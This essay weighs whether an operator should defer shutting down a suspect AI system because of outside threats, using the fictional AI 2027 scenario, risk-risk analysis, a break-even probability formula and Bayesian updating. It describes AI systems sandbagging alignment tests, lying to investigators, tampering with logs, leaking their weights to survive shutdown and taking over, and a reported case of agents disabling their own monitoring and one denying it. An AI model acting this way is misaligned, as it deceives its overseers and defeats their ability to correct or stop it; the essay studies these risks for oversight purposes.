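# Deferring the Shutdown of a Suspect AI System Because of External Threats

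## The argument for keeping a suspect AI system running

Deferring the shutdown of a suspect AI system means keeping it in use for now and planning to reconsider later, even though its operator has real but inconclusive evidence that it pursues aims nobody intended. The operator, a company or a government, usually does this because it believes that the system helps hold off a rival company, a hostile state or a criminal group, and that switching it off would leave people more exposed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders as facing a more general form of this dilemma, in which slowing down risks falling behind and pressing ahead risks losing control.

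### The vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in a fictional month-by-month account of an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 for its own research. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese infiltration.

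Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 seems to have been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes, which are tools that read a network's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, also suggest that if Agent-4 were scheming, OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect it or train it away.

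None of the evidence against Agent-4 is conclusive. The probes raise false alarms, odd results are normal in AI work, and the model organisms show only what OpenBrain would miss if something were wrong. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor, even a less capable one. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. At 50 times the normal pace, a two-month halt would give up about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, if the pace could last that long, but in the story it is about to run into limits.

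A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that a slowdown would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme and unlikely. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm while Agent-3 watches it inside secure datacentres. The CEO feigns neutrality and proposes more safety training, better monitoring and continuing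 at almost full speed.

The story splits here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November, China's leader, now also afraid of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause treaty, but OpenBrain's leadership talks the President out of it, asking, "Why stop when we are winning?" By 2029, the American and Chinese systems have made their own deal under cover of a peace agreement. In mid-2030, the resulting joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

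In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way, but OpenBrain still does not shut Agent-4 down at once. It first locks the shared memory through which the copies communicate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and questions isolated copies about their earlier research. The copies contradict one another, and their lies give OpenBrain the proof it had lacked. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

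OpenBrain loses its lead, roughly as the other side of the committee had predicted. The replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December. America pulls ahead again largely because the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to move most of the computing power of five trailing AI companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. A small committee of humans stays in charge.

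*AI 2027* is fiction written as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, worked forward from the present by asking what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending as a plan, but says the vote to slow down is the better of the two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the lead author's single most likely year for an explosion in AI capability, but his median had already slipped to 2028. In a November 2026 update, the project expected the explosion in 2027 after all. Vice President JD Vance, who might one day cast such a vote, has read the scenario, as Axios' *First look* (2026) noted.

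The story is limited as evidence about the decision itself because it stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned, which the reader knows but the committee does not. Someone could write the same meeting so that the probe results were false alarms and DeepCent won, and the vote to continue would then look prudent.

A vote for shutdown can also end badly, even when the suspicion is right. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of the story, government tests of Agent-4 are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs. The White House orders it shut down anyway, but Agent-4 expected this and has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The United States loses its lead to China because of the shutdown, and Agent-4 survives. In November 2027, it gets its weights posted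 all over the internet, where any government with enough computing power can run them.

### Misalignment, suspicion and proof

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its operators did not intend. OpenBrain writes down the intended aims in a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it. However, most of that training rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. The resulting system is driven to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it tolerates the rest of the Spec much as a profit-minded CEO tolerates regulation. Such a system need not be malicious, and it can do excellent work for months, which is a large part of why its operator wants to keep it.

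Suspicion about an AI system rarely turns into proof. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a company can write a Spec and train a system on it, but cannot check whether the system has absorbed the rules. The company can only report that the system seems to be following them so far, which would be equally true of a system that follows them only while doing so serves its goals. Testing helps less than one would hope. In their scenario, Agent-4's tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well.

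Suspicion is evidence that raises the probability of misalignment without settling the matter. Proof, in practice, is whatever evidence convinces the people with the authority to act, and they can require very different amounts of it. The authors remark that the lies that finally convince OpenBrain's leaders would have been far more than enough for most people. In the variant story, the White House acts on a finding of "more likely than not".

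### Shutdown, a pause in training and a delayed release

Shutdown ends all use of a system, inside and outside the organisation. The operator can reverse it if the weights are kept in storage. A pause in training stops work on stronger models but leaves the current one in use. A delayed release withholds a model from the public while the company continues to use it. People often confuse these measures, although they protect against different things.

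Holding back a model's release can keep a dangerous tool from the public, but it does not protect the company running the model from possible sabotage. In the part of the story that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it escaped. The company "responsibly" holds back the release but keeps running Agent-2 in-house for its own research, and a month later Chinese spies steal it.

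A pause in training has a similar gap, since it would have left Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's network security. Shutting Agent-4 down, however, would also halt much of OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 does most of it. The executives in the story can therefore treat a shutdown as the loss of the lead, and the argument for deferral gets stronger the more an organisation depends on the system it suspects.

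### Three kinds of external threat

The nearest threat is a less careful competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to experts, no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The worry is that if the careful company stops, its customers and influence will pass to a company that checks less, and the world will end up running a worse system. In the variant story, NeuroMorph, a company one month behind OpenBrain, has just retrained a model that it caught misbehaving, and it cannot rule out that the misbehaviour has only become harder to see. It uses the model internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

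When the competitor is a hostile state, the threat is to national survival rather than market share. In the scenario *AI 2027*, defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwar, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reports that President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. He was talking about the pace of the whole industry, not a particular suspect system, but an official could use the same argument to defend keeping one running.

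Criminals and terrorists could pose a threat without leading the AI race if they stole a comparable model or downloaded one after a leak. In the July 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator retrains a small OpenBrain model on public data about biological weapons, and the model then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government in the story believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

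A shutdown helps a competitor or a state because the operator stops making progress while they continue. It helps a criminal group only if the suspect system was doing defensive work, as Agent-4 does when some of its copies attack OpenBrain's network to find weaknesses and others repair them. Anyone who cites an external threat as a reason to defer a shutdown should therefore say which threat it is and what the system does about it.

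### The five premises

Put together, the case for deferral rests on five premises, each of which could turn out false.

1. The system is only suspect: the evidence against it is real but leaves a substantial chance that it is sound. This is false if the evidence already in hand makes misalignment close to certain.

2. The outside threat is serious, in the sense that a rival, a state or a criminal group could do very great harm within the period that matters. It would be false if the adversary lacked the ability or the intention to do such harm, or could not do it before the operator had a trustworthy replacement.

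3. The suspect system reduces that threat. This fails if the harm would be about as likely with the system running as without it, or if the system itself makes the adversary stronger, for instance because the adversary can steal it.

4. Rivals would not match a shutdown. The premise is false if they would stop or slow down too, whether out of fear of their own systems, under a treaty or because a government made them.

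5. No third option does better than both full operation and shutdown. A single workable arrangement that kept most of the protection and removed most of the danger, such as running an older model or giving the suspect one fewer permissions, would make this false.

If all five hold, the operator should keep the system running and return to the question when it knows more. A committee member could think a catastrophe quite possible and still vote to continue because shutting the system down seems worse. This possibility worries some people who work on these systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

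The public debate of 2026 was about slowing AI development in general, but much of it concerned whether rivals would slow down too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. He concluded that democratic governments should coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with China. According to Garekar, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down by itself and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

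The AI Futures Project's earlier work was forecasting, but its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. An operator who has to decide this month whether to keep a suspect system running has no such agreement to rely on, and must ask how probable misalignment has to be before shutdown is the better choice.

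## Weighing the two risks against each other

Regulators faced this kind of choice long before AI companies did, because removing one danger often introduces another. Risk-risk analysis is the practice of comparing the two before acting. For a suspect AI system, the comparison gives a short formula for the probability of misalignment above which shutdown is the better choice. One plausible-looking set of numbers puts that threshold at about 5%, but it is sensitive to the numbers used.

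### Target risks and countervailing risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the method its best-known form in their book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure creates or worsens. For a shutdown, the target risk is harm from the suspect system, and the countervailing risk is the added danger from external threats.

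Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), gives car airbags as an example. According to American regulators, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers since the 1980s. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Most people would readily accept the first trade. The second also saves more people than it kills, but it endangers children to protect adults. Wiener rejects both a "do no harm" policy, which would rule out airbags altogether, and a policy of ignoring side effects. The aim is the largest possible net reduction in risk.

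Weighing the two risks means counting only how much the shutdown decision would change each one. Wiener points out that the relevant danger to a worker cleaning up a toxic waste site is how much riskier that job is than the one the worker would otherwise have. An AI operator has to make the same comparison for both the external threat and the suspect system. A hostile state that would attack whether or not the system is running adds nothing to the case for deferral. Similarly, if an enemy already has the system's weights, as with Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's variant story, shutting the system down will leave part of the target risk in place.

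Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four types, based on whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The regulatory examples below come from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), a critique of the method.

| Type | Harm | People | Example from regulation | Possible result of an AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
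| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamate, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer, led people to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too | A less careful company takes the lead, and its own misaligned system endangers everyone |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water means fewer cancers but more infections | Criminals whom the system would have stopped release a pathogen that endangers everyone |
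| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to lead | Customers of a rival suffer the sabotage that the operator's customers would have suffered |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Stricter fuel-economy rules cut pollution but put some people in less safe cars | A hostile state attacks one country, whereas the suspect system endangered the whole world |

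The AI case can fall into any of the four rows, and an argument for deferral can shift from one to another. In *AI 2027*, fear of DeepCent is partly fear that its AI will be misaligned too (an offset) and partly fear of losing to China (a transformation). The operator has to assume much less in the first case, because if the two catastrophes are alike, it can compare their probabilities and ignore their severity. If the fear is of a hostile state, somebody has to decide how bad defeat would be compared with losing control of AI, and whether a government may expose the whole world to one danger to spare its own citizens another.

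### The benefits that the comparison can miss

Rascoff and Revesz object that risk-risk analysis counts the harmful side effects of caution but leaves out the helpful ones, which they call ancillary benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Similarly, doctors first used aspirin for pain and fever, and later found that it helped prevent heart attacks. Leaving out such benefits biases the analysis against acting. Rascoff and Revesz trace this omission to the method's origins in the American deregulation drives that followed the elections of 1980 and 1994, when opponents of regulation could use it to subtract from a rule's benefits.

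In 1995, Graham and Wiener accepted that "coincident risk reductions" happen but thought them rarer than countervailing risks. They argued that organised groups lobby to shift risks onto people with no voice in the decision, while nobody works to hand out accidental benefits. In their view, an official who noticed such a benefit would either seek political support from the people who gained or trim the measure so that they got nothing without giving something in return.

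Rascoff and Revesz answer that the argument covers, at best, the two types in which the risk moves to different people. Even in those cases, lobbyists have good reason to prefer a proposal with side-benefits, since the people who gain become allies. Many side-benefits are also impossible to remove. Cutting sulphur dioxide can also cut greenhouse gases, and officials have little reason to work to prevent accidental benefits.

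Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger argument, and later versions of the method count both sides. Peking University Law School's abstract for a lecture by Wiener divides side effects into ancillary harms and ancillary benefits. Federal guidance on regulatory analysis also named both, and in 2023 officials proposed changing its wording to "additional benefits and costs". CEI, an American free-market think tank, objected that the change went beyond terminology. By then, Revesz was running Graham's old White House office. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, Graham and Noe (2026) agree with him that benefit-cost analysis is not inherently for or against regulation.

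The executives in *AI 2027* make the same omission when they consider only the lead they would lose by slowing down. The slowdown gives investigators their proof against Agent-4. A shutdown should also make the weights harder to steal, because they would be in offline storage instead of on thousands of busy machines, and the freed computing power could go to safety research.

Graham and Wiener's point about missing voices is also a reason not to defer the shutdown. The people deciding have a large stake in staying ahead, while almost everyone a misaligned system would endanger has no part in the decision. On Graham and Wiener's theory, such a group tends to undercount the target risk.

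### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

A shutdown ordered out of caution can kill people. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because Japan shut down its reactors after a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Every reactor in the country had stopped within 14 months. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose.

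Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had got 28% of its electricity from nuclear power, but by only 15% in Chugoku, where the nuclear share had been 3%. Each region had a single supplier, which needed the government's permission to raise its prices, so prices jumped at different times in different places. Since the jumps came from supply costs rather than changes in household demand, the economists could treat them as something close to an experiment.

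Their monthly data ran from 2007 to 2014 and covered the country's 21 largest cities, which held 28% of its population. They first measured how much the closures had raised electricity prices. They then used household spending on electricity to estimate how consumption responded, and found that it fell one to two months after a price rise, especially in winter. Finally, they looked at how deaths varied with temperature and whether higher electricity prices changed the pattern. Very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more, which makes sense in a country where most heating is electric.

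Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, and more than 4,500 nationwide. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people. The national figure roughly matches the city figure scaled up by population, so it depends on the rest of Japan having responded similarly. Fuel was also expensive, with oil above $100 a barrel in 2012, and the same closures might have killed fewer people when fuel was cheaper.

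An earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), suggested that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That may well be true, but it does not settle whether the closures were a mistake, because closing the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The closures could prevent further accidents, so the deaths they contributed to should be compared with the harm those accidents would have caused, which nobody can observe.

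If every accident killed 130 people, the closures would have had to prevent about 35 accidents in four years to prevent as many deaths as they caused. It is very hard to believe that they prevented that many. But the next accident could have been far worse, and the figure of 130 leaves out deaths in the evacuation and the loss of homes and land. The figure of 4,500 deaths from the closures is also incomplete, because it counts only deaths from cold linked to expensive electricity and leaves out any deaths from dirtier air.

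The Japanese case therefore supports the concern that a shutdown would cause harm. It also shows how a countervailing risk can seem more certain than a target risk simply because it leaves records. An operator with a suspect AI system has no such records for either risk and has to work from probabilities.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the operator must choose between running the system for a fixed period, say a year, and shutting it down. Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, h the probability that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe during that period, and M the loss from that catastrophe. A well-behaved system lowers the probability of external harm by d, and that harm would cause a loss of E.

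Assume for now that a misaligned system gives no protection against outsiders, and that shutdown removes the danger from the system completely. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Running the system adds an expected loss of p·h·M. Shutting it down adds (1 − p)·d·E, because the operator gives up real protection only if the system was sound. Running is therefore better when

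p·h·M < (1 − p)·d·E

To find the break-even probability, p*, set the two sides equal and collect the terms in p:

p*·(h·M + d·E) = d·E

p* = d·E / (h·M + d·E)

Suppose h = 0.2, M = 1, d = 0.02 and E = 0.5. A misaligned system would then have a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe during the year. A sound one would lower the chance of external harm by two percentage points, and that harm would be half as bad as the AI catastrophe. Then h·M is 0.2 and d·E is 0.01, so p* is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. The operator should shut the system down if it thinks the chance of misalignment is higher than that.

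The threshold is low because the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Running a misaligned system costs 20 times as much, in expectation, as shutting down a sound one, so the operator needs odds of better than 20 to 1 that the system is sound. Different inputs give very different thresholds:

| Inputs | p* |
|---|---|
| Base example | 4.8% |
| The system lowers external risk by only 0.2 percentage points (d = 0.002) | 0.5% |
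| External harm is as bad as the AI catastrophe (E = 1) | 9.1% |
| The system lowers external risk by 10 percentage points (d = 0.1) | 20% |
| A misaligned system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe (h = 0.02) | 33% |
| Both of the last two changes | 71% |

The assumption that a misaligned system merely fails to protect anyone may be too kind. Such a system could actively help the enemy, as Agent-4 does in the variant story. Let a be the amount by which a misaligned system raises the probability of external harm. Running one then costs h·M + a·E, and the formula becomes

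p* = d·E / (h·M + a·E + d·E)

p* falls from 4.8% to 3.8% if a is 0.1, and to 2.2% if a is 0.5. The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction, since a misaligned system might guard the network well for months because that suits its plans. If it protected its operator as well as a sound system would, p* would be d·E/(h·M), or 5%. In this example, p* therefore depends little on whether a misaligned system still defends its operator, but active help to the enemy can cut it by more than half.

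Suppose a shutdown removes only half the danger because copies of the system have already escaped. Half of h·M then drops out of the comparison and p* rises to 9.1%, which favours deferral. If a shutdown also brings ancillary benefits worth 0.004 on the same scale, whether or not the system is misaligned, subtracting them from the 0.01 of lost protection lowers p*, to 2.9% in the
original comparison. Benefits worth more than 0.01 would make shutdown the better choice even for a system that was certainly sound.

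The formula is perhaps most useful for working out what a vote to continue implies. A committee member who thinks misalignment is 10% likely and accepts the base figures for h, M and E can consistently vote to continue only if they believe the system lowers the chance of external catastrophe by more than 4.4 percentage points. If they think misalignment is 50% likely, the threshold is 40 points. That is a large reduction to expect from one system in one year, and colleagues can ask how the system would achieve it.

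### Objections to expected loss

One objection is that the numbers are made up. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions, and warn that a company facing a numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a general introduction to the field, also warns that experts may skew their judgments to get the decision they prefer. Because the thresholds range from 0.5% to 71%, an operator that wants to keep the system running can probably find inputs that allow it.

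Paté-Cornell nevertheless prefers numbers to words such as "serious", which do not allow a consistent comparison of risks and hide how one risk depends on another. Hidden dependence is a particular problem for AI, because the abilities that make a system good at defence (a high d) also make it more dangerous if it is misaligned (a high h). An operator who describes the system as indispensable against hackers and fairly harmless if misaligned is probably making a mistake, which is easier to see when both claims are expressed as numbers. Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates should inform these decisions but not settle them. That seems right for p*, at least while a small change in the inputs can reverse the answer.

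Another difficulty is that an extreme value of M can in effect settle the decision by itself. Suppose M is the death of all eight billion people and E is a war that kills eight million, so that E is 0.001 of M. With the other inputs unchanged, p* falls to about one in 10,000, and hardly any operator could be that sure a capable system is safe. Adding the value of future generations to M would lower the threshold further. A defender of deferral can fairly reply that some outside threats are also extreme. The terrorists in *AI 2027* might destroy civilisation if they got the weights, and a threat of that size brings E close to M and p* back up to about 9%.

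Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing everything as equal to the certain loss of 1%, and many people do not. Paté-Cornell considers expected value insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The usual remedy is to keep the probabilities and change the scale for measuring losses. If the operator squares each loss, for instance, M stays at 1 while E drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and p* falls to 2.4%. Risk aversion therefore favours shutdown as long as the AI catastrophe is the larger loss, and would favour deferral if the external harm were larger.

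The operator may also have much better evidence for one risk than for the other, such as months of test results behind its estimate of p and a single intelligence briefing behind d. Paté-Cornell distinguishes a fair die, whose odds everyone knows, from a die that may be loaded, and says that a single probability can cover both kinds of uncertainty. In the break-even formula, a d that is known to be 0.02 gives the same answer as a d that could be anywhere from zero to 0.04 with an average of 0.02. Discounting the less certain figure would give more weight to whichever risk happened to leave better records, and a risk can be hard to measure and still be large, as the Japanese case shows. Weak evidence does justify looking for more, provided that the search is quick and the suspect system cannot interfere with it.

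Deferring the shutdown also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. At the break-even point of the base example, the operator accepts a 4.8% times 20%, or nearly 1%, chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill almost everyone, each person on Earth faces a nearly one in 100 risk of dying from it that year. Koessler and colleagues report that British rules for nuclear plants treat a risk to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. That limit is about 95 times lower.

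A fixed limit of that kind would rule out shutdown as well as deferral, so it isn't a decisive argument for shutdown. If the external harm would kill half of humanity, a shutdown that reduces protection against it by two percentage points also raises each person's risk of death by about one percentage point. Limits on nuclear plants work because keeping a plant closed is fairly safe, but the argument for deferral is that shutting down an AI system may not be.

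Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as another possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. Nobody could obtain consent from the whole world, and people left exposed to an enemy by a shutdown would not have consented to that either. The main disagreement is about responsibility. Many moral traditions hold that an operator whose own system kills people has done something worse than an operator who failed to stop a rival's attack. Someone who thought it ten times worse could multiply M by ten, which would lower p* to 0.5%. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to protect its citizens would raise E instead.

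Other people would follow a precautionary rule instead of comparing expected losses. In the European Commission's version, which Neidell and colleagues quote, institutions may take protective measures before anyone has fully established that a danger is real or serious. Neidell and colleagues object that people who apply the principle consider only the danger of acting and overlook the danger of the alternative. In the AI case, one side could invoke the principle against the suspect system and the other against the foreign enemy. On a modest reading, the principle means only that an operator need not wait for proof. The break-even rule already allows this, since its threshold of 4.8% is far short of proof.

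A stricter approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This always favours shutdown here, however terrible the external threat. Running the system makes the external harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst case is both that harm and an AI catastrophe. After a complete shutdown, the worst case is the external harm alone.

A milder version compares regrets, meaning how much worse off the operator would be for choosing wrongly. Running a misaligned system carries an expected regret of h·M, and shutting down a sound one carries d·E. An operator minimizing the larger regret would run the system only if d·E were greater than h·M, that is, if p* were above 50%. In the base example, it would shut the system down.

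Both rules are flawed because neither includes p. They give the same answer for a system that has failed every test and for one that has passed them all but might still be misaligned. An operator following the worst-case rule would have to switch off Agent-3, the older model that raised the alarm, along with Agent-4.

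## Estimating the danger from the system itself

To use the break-even rule, an operator needs separate estimates of p, the chance that the system is misaligned, and h, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it were. Lies, deliberately poor test results and odd internal activity are mainly evidence about p. The estimate of h depends on what the system can do, what it has access to and how quickly somebody would stop it.

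METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar division when it examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds to p, and means and opportunity together make up h.

### Why a low risk can rest on either estimate

Suppose company A thinks its system is 1% likely to be misaligned, but has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Company B thinks its system is 50% likely to be misaligned, but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Both companies face a 0.5% risk of catastrophe.

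With the base figures for external harm, A should keep its system running, because shutting it down would give up about 0.01 in protection and avoid only 0.005 in AI risk. B has no reason to prefer either option, because its system has an even chance of being misaligned, so its expected protection is only 0.005, equal to the AI risk.

One bad discovery can raise a low estimate of p overnight, whereas a low estimate of h tends to rise gradually as the developer trains more capable models and gives them more access.

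Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both kinds of argument. It rates misalignment risk as low for Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, the company's most capable models in mid-July. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code, copying its weights to outside computers and undermining decisions in governments. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic then divided misalignment into three kinds. For each, it multiplied the likelihood of the misalignment by the harm it could do and by the chance that nobody would stop it in time.

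| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if present | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown, and present in most situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

Anthropic has already seen the known kind of misalignment, so the case for tolerating it has to rest on h. For unknown misalignment that is present in most situations, the case rests mainly on p. Anthropic argues that its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. Its second argument is that when it deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic has been less confident in this second argument since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing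 AI models.

Much of this depends on another claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. If the claim is right, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If it is wrong, several of the low estimates should rise together, because a system that could hide its aims during testing could probably hide its actions later too. Multiplying small numbers is misleading when a single mistake could make all of them too small. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and puts the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations.

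### METR's review of Anthropic's rating

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but had serious doubts about the reasoning behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

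They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR accepted a low h and left p fairly open. That is a reasonable basis for running the models of July 2026, but it will not remain adequate as models improve, and it offers little reassurance to the operator of something like Agent-4. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, suggests that it could become inadequate soon. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time through speeding up AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early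 warning threshold.

Doubts about a method should raise the estimate it produces. Suppose a company's methods put the risk at 0.1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they are missing the real danger, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times the original figure. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company raised its risk rating to "low" because it had become less certain, not because it had found new evidence of danger.

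### From a warning sign to a probability

Suppose an operator initially thinks its system has a 1% chance of being misaligned. It then sees a warning sign that appears in 60% of misaligned systems and 10% of sound ones. Among 10,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned and 9,900 sound, and the sign would appear in 60 of the misaligned ones and 990 of the sound ones. The chance that the operator's system is misaligned is therefore now 60 in 1,050, or about 5.7%.

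This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If t is the share of misaligned systems that show the sign and f is the share of sound ones that do (the false-alarm rate), then

new p = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The result of 5.7% is above the break-even value of 4.8% in the base example, so the operator should shut the system down. If the sign instead appears in 20% of sound systems, there are 1,980 false alarms and 60 true alarms, so p is only about 2.9% and the operator should keep the system running. The decision changes when the false-alarm rate passes about 12%.

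Hardly any operator will know the false-alarm rate that precisely. If an operator runs the test on 50 models it believes are sound and five of them trigger an alarm, its best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The operator also can't be certain that all 50 models are sound. If some of the five are misaligned, their alarms are real, and the operator will overestimate the false-alarm rate and be too slow to shut its system down.

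The 60% figure is uncertain for a different reason. Researchers can measure it on model organisms, but a system that became misaligned by accident may behave differently, especially if it is better at hiding its misalignment.

The starting probability matters just as much. An operator who starts at 0.5% and has a 10% false-alarm rate also ends up at 2.9%, so two committee members can agree on every test result and still vote differently. Neither is necessarily unreasonable, because nobody has a large sample of similar past systems to estimate the starting probability from. They can at least write down their starting probabilities before they see the test results, which makes it harder to choose one that gives the answer they want.

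Several warning signs together can establish that a system is dangerous, but only if they are independent. A second sign with the same 60% and 10% rates would raise p from 5.7% to about 27%. But if both signs came from the same fault in the testing software, the second would add nothing. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 included probe readings and an experiment with random noise, two different methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The repeated alarms from the probes are weaker evidence than they look, since a single badly made probe can raise many false alarms.

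### Behaviour with an innocent explanation

OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

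The agents may have been trying too hard to finish their work, with the monitoring happening to be in the way, or they may have been trying to avoid being watched, with one of them lying to cover it up. The denial makes the second, more worrying explanation more likely, though AI models also give false accounts of their work for more mundane reasons. How much the incident should raise p depends on how often a sound system would do the same thing. If over-persistence is common among sound systems, the false-alarm rate is high and the incident should raise p only a little.

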